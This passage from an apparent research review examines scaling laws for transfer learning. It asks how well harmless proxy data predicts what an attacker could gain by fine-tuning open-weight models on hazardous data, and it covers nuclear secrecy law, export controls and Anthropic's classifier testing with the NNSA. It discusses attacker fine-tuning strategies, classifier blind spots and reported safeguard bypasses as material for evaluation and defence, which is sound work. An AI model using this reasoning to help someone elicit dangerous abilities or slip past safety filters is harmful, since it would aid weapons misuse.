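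Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, they concluded that making a model ten times larger is worth about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. When Python data is scarce, a model trained from scratch soon stops improving with size, while a pretrained model keeps improving. If the same held in a hazardous field, an attacker with very little target data could make up for much of the shortage by choosing a larger open-weight model.

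"Scaling Laws for Transfer" interprets $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. The value for transfer from English to Python can differ from the value for Python to English. Replacing half the English with code in other programming languages lowered $\alpha$ to 0.096 and raised $k$ to 210,000, but $\beta$ stayed at 0.38. The paper infers that $\beta$ depends only on the type of model and the target, but two pretraining mixtures and a single target are limited evidence for that conclusion.

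The other programming languages are closely related proxy data for Python. For the 40-million-parameter model above, they raise the effective data transferred to about 546 million characters, nearly four times the figure for English alone. Without any fine-tuning, the advantage over English alone is about tenfold. The team had expected a larger benefit, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on related languages.

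The researchers also checked whether the English text contained hidden Python. Without fine-tuning, the larger models pretrained on English did about as well on Python as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English. If hidden Python explained all of this, adding another 0.3% of Python to the pretraining text should have doubled the effective data. It rose 4.5 times, which suggests that hidden Python explained less than a third of the effect. Evaluators would need a similar check in a hazardous field, where dangerous documents that slipped past a filter could make harmless data look more useful than it is.

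### When pretraining hurts

The law applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch, so pretraining had the same effect as removing some of the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state from which the model adapts poorly. However, they did little to optimize the fine-tuning settings, and they warn that large models may behave differently.

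Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *ATLAS*, a study of scaling across human languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. Models trained from a multilingual checkpoint did better at first, but models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. No attacker is likely to have that much hazardous text, so ossification probably matters little for safety tests.

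### The transfer gap

Hernandez's law has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so it cannot predict what more of that data would do. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested a law that includes it, borrowed from earlier work on images:

$$L(p, f) = \left(A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G\right) \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the target data, $p$ is the number of pretraining steps, and $f$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and $A$ scales the part that pretraining can reduce. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not the ones in Hernandez's law, and $G$ is the transfer gap, not the gain ratio.

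As pretraining continues, $A \cdot p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $G \cdot f^{-\beta} + E$. The transfer gap is therefore the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce. A small gap means that pretraining alone can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss.

Barnett took saved copies of one 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of text from five datasets, 750 runs in all. The last column below is calculated from the fitted values:

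| Dataset | Transfer gap $G$ (95% interval) | $\beta$ | Loss due to the gap after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.57 (2.34–3.05) | 0.123 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95–1.98) | 0.126 | 0.55 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 (0.44–0.86) | 0.159 | 0.20 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 (0.52–0.60) | 0.228 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00–0.17) | 0.059 | 0.11 |

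Of these datasets, the invented encyclopedia most resembles secret research, because no earlier text could have taught the model its facts. By the end of pretraining, the term that pretraining can reduce had fallen to about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so additional general text would have been almost useless. The mathematics papers were also new to the model, since they appeared after its pretraining data was collected, but they resemble many older papers and their gap is tiny.

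A small gap can mean that the target contains little for a model to learn, rather than that pretraining taught the model a lot about it. Barnett had expected a large gap for the cat genome, which has little in common with ordinary text, but its irreducible loss is by far the highest of the five, so a model can learn little about it from either source. A string of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. The Enron emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though the model had seen the emails in pretraining.

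The gaps are also hard to compare directly, because each belongs to a curve with its own exponent. The cat genome's gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, but after 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning the two contribute about the same loss. For the encyclopedia, a version of the law without $E$ predicted the results just as well, so the data don't clearly separate the gap from the irreducible loss. The largest fine-tuning set had only 1,100 tokens, less than two pages of text.

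Setting the loss with and without pretraining equal gives the amount of fine-tuning data $f_2$ that a model without pretraining would need to match one that had $f_1$:

$$f_2 = f_1 \cdot \left(\frac{A + G}{A \cdot p^{-\alpha} + G}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

(The version printed in Barnett's appendix does not follow from the equation before it, and would make pretraining reduce the effective data.) For the encyclopedia, this formula implies that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by more than $10^{16}$, which is absurd. Part of the problem is that the law, which was fitted only to models that already had substantial pretraining, implies a loss of nearly 290 for a model with none. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

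The small exponent also turns a slight error in a measured loss into a very large error in the equivalent amount of data. With $\beta = 0.123$, halving the part of the loss above $E$ takes about 280 times as much fine-tuning data, and with the mathematics exponent it takes more than 100,000 times as much.

### Exchange rates between fields

Work since 2025 has measured many more pairs of data and has begun to give each source its own exchange rate. The simplest version comes from medical imaging. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained models to fill in missing parts of scans. They first fitted a curve for each type of scan using only scans of that type. They then trained a model on type A, tested it on type B, and found the rate $\tau$ that best fits

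$$L_{A \to B}(T) = E_B + \frac{C_B}{(\tau T)^{\beta_B}}$$

$T$ is the number of training samples from A, and $E_B$, $C_B$ and $\beta_B$ come from B's own curve. Each sample from A counts as $\tau$ samples from B. From abdominal CT to PET scans of the head and neck, $\tau$ was 0.04, so 25 CT scans were equivalent to one PET scan. Between abdominal CT and abdominal MRI, it was roughly a half. Lee and colleagues report a higher rate from CT to MRI (0.56) than from MRI to CT (0.42), but their breakdown of the training data implies 0.47 and 0.56, respectively, so it is unclear which direction has the higher rate.

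Longpre and colleagues added similar weights to a law for multilingual text, based on 774 training runs. For language mixtures not used to fit it, the law explained 82% of the variation, up from 64% without the weights. Across all language pairs, how much language A helped language B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A, though the two tended to match for related languages that share a script, such as French and Spanish.

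The laws from Lee and Barnett differ on whether enough proxy data could fully replace target data. Under Lee's constant exchange rate it could, since a rate of 0.04 only means collecting 25 times as much data, but under Barnett's transfer gap no amount would be enough. Lee's team tested their law only on mixtures that contained some scans of the target type, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a gap. A gap seems more plausible for knowledge made up of specific facts, because collecting more harmless data doesn't supply the facts that such data lacks.

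The contributions of different data sources also may not simply add up. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) found that scaling laws with terms for interactions between fields predicted the results of held-out models better than a standard law without them.

### The value of proxy data in target data

An evaluator who can safely use both kinds of data could find the exchange rate in four steps:

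1. Set aside some target text for testing.
2. Fine-tune copies of the model on increasing amounts of the remaining target text, and fit a curve to their losses on the test text.
3. Fine-tune another copy on proxy data and measure its loss on the same test text.
4. Find the amount of target data at which the curve reaches that loss.

Suppose the target field is watch repair and the proxy field is bicycle repair (all the numbers here are invented). The model's loss on watch-repair text starts at 3, and after $D$ million tokens of watch-repair training it is

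$$L(D) = 1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 + D}}$$

Three million tokens bring the loss down to 2.0, and 24 million bring it to 1.4. Turning the equation round gives the amount of watch-repair data that matches any loss:

$$D = \left(\frac{2}{L - 1}\right)^2 - 1$$

Suppose that 60 million tokens of bicycle text bring the loss on watch-repair text to 2.0. That makes them equivalent to 3 million watch-repair tokens, or one for every 20 bicycle tokens. If another 60 million bicycle tokens lower the loss only to 1.9, the whole 120 million are equivalent to about 3.9 million watch-repair tokens, so in the second batch it took about 64 bicycle tokens to match one watch-repair token. If bicycle text can never bring the loss below 1.8, even an unlimited supply is equivalent to only 5.25 million watch-repair tokens.

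Proxy training can look much weaker than its gain ratio suggests when it is measured by the amount of the attacker's data it could replace. Suppose an attacker has 24 million tokens of watch-repair text, which would lower the loss by 1.6. The evaluator's 60 million tokens of bicycle text lowered it by 1.0, a gain ratio of 0.63. But 3 million tokens of the watch-repair text, an eighth of the attacker's data, would have lowered the loss by the same amount. Early tokens lower the loss more than later ones, so a model can get well over half the improvement from a small part of the data.

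The attacker would gain very little from bicycle text. If its 3-million-token value adds to the 24 million, the loss falls from 1.40 to 1.38. Harmless data is most useful to someone who, like the evaluator, has nothing better.

### Why the conversion needs target data

Steps 1 and 2 both require target data, and an evaluator of a hazardous field usually has little or none. Suppose the evaluator of watch repair could somehow measure the fall from 3.0 to 2.0 but had no target curve. The true curve might have the form $1 + 2(1+D)^{-b}$ with any of several exponents $b$:

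| Exponent $b$ | Watch-repair tokens that the bicycle text is worth | Loss after 24 million watch-repair tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 million | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 3 million | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1.08 |

The proxy result is the same in every row. In the top row, the attacker does only slightly better than the evaluator did with bicycle text, while in the bottom row the attacker removes nearly all the loss that training can remove.

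Published conversions avoid this problem because their target data is harmless. Rathi and Radford, for example, took their compute comparison from a curve for models of several sizes trained on unfiltered text, including medical text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training methods using a curve over different amounts of target data, and stays within the measured range.

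The curve could instead be borrowed from a similar harmless field, but the evidence that this would work is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found nearly parallel curves for models trained on six languages, which suggests similar exponents. In Lee's medical scans, however, the exponents ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, and Barnett's fine-tuning exponents also differed almost fourfold. The table above also has a fourfold spread, which is enough to make the prediction nearly useless.

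*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how to predict a target field's scaling curve using only training runs on a source field. The method uses a known transformation from the source data to the target data, such as one that discards detail, and calculates how much information the transformation preserves. Nobody has such a transformation from published biology to secret weapons research.

A small amount of target data would help a great deal, though. In the example, a single run on one million watch-repair tokens would end with a loss of 2.68, 2.41 or 2.00, depending on the exponent. These values are easily far enough apart to distinguish the three curves if their general form is known. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that anyone deciding whether to collect more data run a similar test by fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of what they already have. Extending the curve too far is risky. Lee's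 team used runs of up to 100,000 samples to predict results at 200,000 with an error of 1.2%, but that is only twice as much data, and an attacker might have a hundred times as much as the evaluator.

### Loss is an average over every word

Most of these laws predict loss, but an evaluator cares about what a model can do. Suppose ten tokens in every thousand carry the measurements that make a procedure work. If training lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 and changes nothing else, the average loss falls by only 0.02. Bicycle text made about the same difference to the attacker above, but here that difference could decide whether the procedure succeeds. A model may also lower its loss by picking up a field's style, as may have happened with the medical articles in *DETER*.

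Loss tracks ability in some settings. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examined when a lower pretraining loss brings better results on chemical tasks, and found cases where loss alone did not predict those results. Rathi and Radford used loss for their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for question-and-answer tests to show any effect of filtering.

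An evaluator could instead draw the target curve in test scores and follow the same four steps. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a law directly to the error rates of small image models. In their law, the benefits of pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data add up, so extra pretraining lowers the error rate by the same amount however much fine-tuning data there is, whereas in Barnett's law the benefit of pretraining shrinks as fine-tuning data grows. The two forms would give different exchange rates, and an evaluator would need runs at several combinations of data amounts to choose between them.

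A curve is also useful only if scores rise smoothly. When a task requires all of many pieces of knowledge, as in the second toy model from Donoway and colleagues, the score may stay near zero until the model learns the last pieces. Proxy data would then appear to have no value, even if it had supplied most of the pieces.

### Exchange rates change with model size

If Hernandez's law held that far, a model a thousand times larger would get about 14 times as much effective data from the same pretraining, since $1000^{0.38}$ is about 13.8. An exchange rate measured on a small model would then undervalue the proxy data for a large one. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found the same tendency in particle physics, where larger models gained more from pretraining on a suitable mixture of simulated events.

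This seems to conflict with the finding that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as they grow, but both can be true if harmless data becomes more valuable with model size and target data becomes even more valuable. Hernandez's team held the amount of target data fixed, while Rathi and Radford's unfiltered models saw more medical text as they got larger. An attacker with a small, fixed collection of target data is closer to the Python experiment.

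The amount of training also matters. Lee and colleagues held each exchange rate constant across the range they studied, but say it could shift at larger scales, as models move from learning general features to learning details specific to one kind of scan. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) proposes a law in which the effects of model size and data depend on the mixture, so the best mixture changes with the computing budget.

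### Proxy training without any target data

Hernandez's and Barnett's laws describe long pretraining on general data followed by fine-tuning on target data. For an evaluator who has only proxy data, the amount of fine-tuning data in the equations is zero, even if the proxy data takes the place of the pretraining data.

Both laws break down when there is no fine-tuning data, which is the case that interests evaluators most. At $D_F = 0$, Hernandez's equation gives no transfer, although the models had already learned some Python before fine-tuning. The team worked around this by treating the model as if it had trained on a single character, and called the resulting estimates speculative. Barnett's equation gives an infinite loss at $f = 0$ unless one adds 1 to the number of tokens, and the smallest fine-tuning set had ten tokens.

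An attacker may pretrain a model on general data, then train it on harmless data from a related field, and then on the target data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) studied this order for code and mathematics in models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. Mixing specialised data with general text in the middle stage gave better results after fine-tuning than switching entirely to specialised data. The value of proxy data thus depends partly on what the trainer mixes with it.

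*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models do better in a specialised field when its data is included in pretraining, and that matching this performance through fine-tuning requires a larger model. An exchange rate measured by mixing data during pretraining, as in the language study, may therefore not hold for an attacker who starts from a finished open-weight model.

A useful experiment would take a finished model and vary the amounts of proxy and target data together, including zero for each, in several pairs of harmless fields. The results would show whether a transfer gap remains when the harmless data comes from a neighbouring field instead of general text. The experiment need not take much computing power, since Barnett's 750 runs used less than a millionth of what was used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B.

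### Reinforcement learning has no exchange rate yet

All the conversions so far concern models that learn to predict or label data. In reinforcement learning, the usual laws relate a model's success rate to computing power within one field. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, which Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, write as

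$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the success rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the eventual ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible improvement, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. The 2025 study tested its curves on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they don't measure transfer to other kinds of problems.

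Cheng, Huang and colleagues did test other fields. They fitted curves to two reinforcement learning runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics with some programming, and then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. Mathematics scores followed the predictions well, but programming and planning scores were less predictable. They also trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. For those tasks, an exchange rate from one model would have the wrong sign for the other. When proxy training makes a model worse at the target, no positive amount of target data has the same effect.

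The laws may not exist for every kind of task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in two computer games and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computing. Average game scores were too uneven to extrapolate, so the team ranked the agents by how often each outscored another on the same levels. In one game, the best model size did not change steadily with computing power, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

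It is also unclear what unit to use when converting one kind of data into another. In supervised training, an evaluator can count tokens, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, which change as it improves. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, when mathematics problems were scarce, results depended mainly on the total amount of training and much less on the number of distinct problems. An attacker with a few hazardous tasks might therefore benefit considerably from repeating them, in which case a count of distinct tasks would understate how useful the collection is.

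*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to connecting these scaling laws to reinforcement learning. It found that a chess model's performance after reinforcement learning was predictable from its pretraining loss. If that held more widely, an evaluator could use loss to estimate how much target data a given amount of proxy data is worth, and then predict the effect of reinforcement learning. But the result may not generalize, because it comes only from chess, where a program can check every move.

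Many dangerous tasks can't be marked automatically. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, with open-ended tasks that another model has to judge. Training on open-ended chat prompts improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on those subjects did. Performance on open-ended tasks levelled off under automatic marking, whatever the prompts were, and further improvement required a judging model. Security puzzles are also marked automatically, so an evaluator who trains a model on them may learn little about how far it could improve at planning a laboratory procedure.

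## Laws and secrecy rules that keep hazardous data from evaluators

Measuring a gain ratio or an exchange rate requires training on at least some target data. In nuclear weapons research, the law keeps that data from nearly everyone outside government. In biology and chemistry, the law mostly limits whom evaluators may share information with, and much of the remaining caution is voluntary.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

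Congress carried the Manhattan Project's rigid secrecy over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. The Act, which Congress rewrote in 1954, protects a category called Restricted Data. The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes information that the government has declassified or removed from it.

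Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives two examples from the 1970s. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 a court issued a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that nobody had set out those particular concepts together before.

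A language model may do much the same when it combines scattered facts into one answer. Zhang and Henderson think that a model's instructions for building a bomb could well be Restricted Data even if all its training text was public. They suggest that if the model is open-weight and anyone can extract the information, the weights themselves might be born secret. For a closed model with working filters, the label might apply only to the outputs. An evaluator who fine-tuned an open model until it could design a weapon might therefore have a file that is legally a nuclear secret.

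The criminal penalties depend on intent. Under the statute in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, someone who communicates Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only has reason to believe the data will be used that way, the maximum is ten years. Acquiring the data is an offence under the neighbouring section only if the person intends one of those results. A stricter rule, also on govinfo, makes it an offence for government employees, contractors and licensees to knowingly pass Restricted Data to anyone without authorisation.

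On this wording, an honest evaluator probably commits no crime just by getting a dangerous answer out of a model. The legal risk comes from passing the answer on, for instance in a report or by releasing the weights. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to take the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They suggest that a company's public warnings about its own models could be used against it in the same way. A successful fine-tuning test would be stronger evidence, because the evaluator would know exactly what the model could produce. However, the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts.

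An evaluator may also be unable to tell whether an answer is Restricted Data. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Title 10*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly but need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. This process fits awkwardly with the idea that information can be born secret, because the Act's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on any such decision. An evaluator who has heard nothing from the department might therefore wrongly assume that an answer is unclassified.

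Evaluators also have difficulty getting experts to check a model's answers. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate, because a comment could tell others which claims are right. A model's unpublished answer is not open literature, but these experts must submit any material that might contain Restricted Data for official review. A private evaluator could therefore fine-tune a model on public nuclear physics and still have nobody to grade its most worrying answers.

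Even public training data may contain secrets. Under the same federal rules, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, so a collection of web pages can include Restricted Data that somebody leaked years ago. Only someone with access to Restricted Data could reliably find and remove it. Zhang and Henderson think the Act may leave the states no authority over nuclear information, so a state could not easily solve these problems by exempting testers.

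### Anthropic's work with the nuclear agency

One solution is for the government to do the testing itself, since it holds the data. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the nuclear stockpile within the Department of Energy, began looking for ways someone could misuse Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to develop weapons. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

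After a year of this testing, the two organisations built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic says the secrecy was harder to deal with than the technical work. The NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could give the other the data that would best test the classifier.

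Anthropic and the NNSA solved this with synthetic prompts. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and supplied some example prompts. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used the examples to generate hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

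The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Together these figures reveal what the test contained. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$0.948\,h + (1-h) = 0.962$$

which gives an $h$ of about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use.

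The difference matters most for false alarms. In a test of 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. In real traffic, if one conversation in 100,000 were worrying, the same classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every worrying conversation. Anthropic's classifier raised some false alarms after the company began running it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

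This work tests a filter around a finished model. It does not measure what Claude could learn from fine-tuning on nuclear data, and a filter on a company's servers cannot protect an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. The method does carry over to fine-tuning tests. The synthetic prompts were a proxy, but people who knew the real material supplied the examples and checked the labels. The gpt-oss evaluators had no comparable check on whether their training data resembled what an attacker would use.

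### Export controls on biology and chemistry

For biological and chemical information, the main legal obstacle in the United States is export control. Two sets of regulations apply, which Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, compare from the point of view of a biology evaluator:

| | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
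|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Main purpose | Controlling goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses | Controlling military goods and knowledge |
| Biological information covered | Proprietary knowledge of how to produce listed pathogens and toxins | Technical data on agents designed or modified for military use |
| Sharing with allies | Often needs no licence for the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which works against chemical and biological proliferation | Nearly always needs authorisation, even for Canada, Britain and Australia |

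The EAR also have "catch-all" rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these forbid exporting any item, listed or not, to someone the exporter knows will use it for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* says this can happen in a conversation, on a site visit or by sending non-public data. If an American tester in Washington sends controlled results to a British colleague in California, the law treats it as an export to Britain. The prompts, the model's answers and the final report can all contain controlled information, so a single evaluation may need several authorisations from both agencies.

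This is a serious problem for evaluators because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish evaluations within weeks. A company can reduce the delay by applying early, since both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years. That helps more with permanent staff than with a specialist brought in to evaluate one model.

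### Published information and confidential tests

Both regimes exclude public information. The EAR exclude material that is available to anyone and can be shared without restriction, including material on open websites. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and covers information that became public through specified routes. Evaluators can therefore train on published papers without an export licence, even if the team includes foreign nationals.

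The model's answers may still be controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model can combine public facts into something that has never appeared in print, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, worked with a former State Department export expert to ask models from four US developers simple questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were right.

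Research intended for publication can also be exempt from export control, but confidentiality can remove the exemption. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a nondisclosure agreement about research, or letting a sponsor approve the results before publication, brings the work under export control. METR's review of the gpt-oss tests was subject to both conditions. If a review like that involved controlled biological information, the reviewers probably could not rely on the exemption.

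The exclusions therefore suit evaluators poorly, because they are most useful to researchers who publish everything. Responsible evaluators in this field have good reasons not to publish the training data or the model's best answers, and sharing this unpublished material with a foreign colleague may require a licence.

It is less clear whether export law restricts a test that involves only Americans. CSET says the regulations do not or could not cover activities that take place wholly inside the United States without any foreign persons. Bloomfield and colleagues are more worried, because the EAR also forbid Americans, wherever they are, from providing any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. A tester might fear that getting a model to describe steps towards a weapon counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should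 not, because testing a model is very different from making a weapon, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm this.

### Whether the rules make biosecurity worse

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that rules meant to stop biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them. A company that cannot wait for licences can exclude its foreign experts, test less thoroughly or risk breaking the law. The first two make it more likely that a dangerous ability will go unnoticed, and a model can reach users worldwide as soon as it is released. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025, when it listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

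The argument for keeping the rules is that a working method for making a weapon is dangerous whoever produced it, even if it came from a test. According to Just Security, a company that makes a closed model available is also probably the legal exporter of whatever the model tells foreign users, even if a user tricked it into answering. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this liability gives companies a reason to test their models carefully. Simply lifting the controls would end the delays but also remove that incentive.

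Their proposal is meant to keep the incentive. They ask both agencies to publish guidance for evaluators, guarantee response times and create a narrow exemption, or safe harbour, for approved organisations, perhaps only those with staff from low-risk countries. These organisations would have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and submit to audits. Under the proposal, the agencies would also address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time. This seems better than a general authorisation, because somebody should check how evaluators guard their hazardous data and the models they train on it.

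Just Security recommends that companies also adopt technology control plans, which they can do under the current rules. Universities and defence contractors already use these plans to decide who may see controlled information. Under such a plan, a company would log how staff use internal models, screen the people who work on them and restrict access to the results. Foreign experts could then work on most of an evaluation, but not on the controlled parts, where an evaluator often most needs their advice.

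### When access to the model becomes an export

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department extended export controls to the models themselves. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. The department was reacting to reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate out its foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

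Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Under the order, a foreign institute like this one would have needed a licence even to send the model a prompt. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

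The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. But if the order is lawful, the department can stop a foreign evaluator halfway through a test, even when the training data is harmless.

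### Rules in other countries

Britain and the EU countries belong to the Australia Group and control many of the same biological and chemical items. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires authorisation to send listed technology out of the EU, including electronically, but exempts public information and basic scientific research. It has no general equivalent of the American rule on conversations with foreign colleagues, though it restricts technical help with weapons. China's 2020 Export Control Law is closer to the American rule because it covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreign people or organisations.

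In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as possible excuses. It does not list safety testing, so a commercial evaluator holding weapons documents would have to persuade a court that testing is a reasonable excuse.

A closer precedent for a tester's exemption comes from child protection. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate images of child sexual abuse. Without an exemption, the testers could commit a crime by producing the images. A similar law for weapons information would remove the doubt about a British evaluator's legal position, but it would not give the evaluator access to other governments' secrets.

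### Grading biological data by hazard

Much hazardous biological data is legal to download. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting the most worrying part of it in future. They sort data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what it could teach an AI model:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
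|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread and survive | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
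| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. An independent board would write them, and they would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Decisions would have a guaranteed time limit and scientists could appeal them, because similar committees for human genetic data have sometimes taken months.

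The secure environments could be very useful for testing proxy data. An approved researcher would send code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check every result before releasing it. No one could take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An evaluator would not need the weights, since a gain ratio requires only three scores, which could be released safely. Health researchers already use environments of this kind, though not for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

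Their scheme explicitly assumes that data mainly gives a model abilities closely related to its content. If models could learn about dangerous viruses from large amounts of other data, the levels would need revision. The gain ratio is one way to check this assumption. A high ratio would mean that evaluators can trust their harmless data, but also that attackers don't need hazardous data. If the ratio is low, restricting data protects people, but proxy tests underestimate what an attacker with the data could do. Black's fine-tuning of Evo 2 gives the scheme some support, because human viruses helped more than bacteriophages did. Jassi Pannu, who worked on both studies, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to make their best guess.

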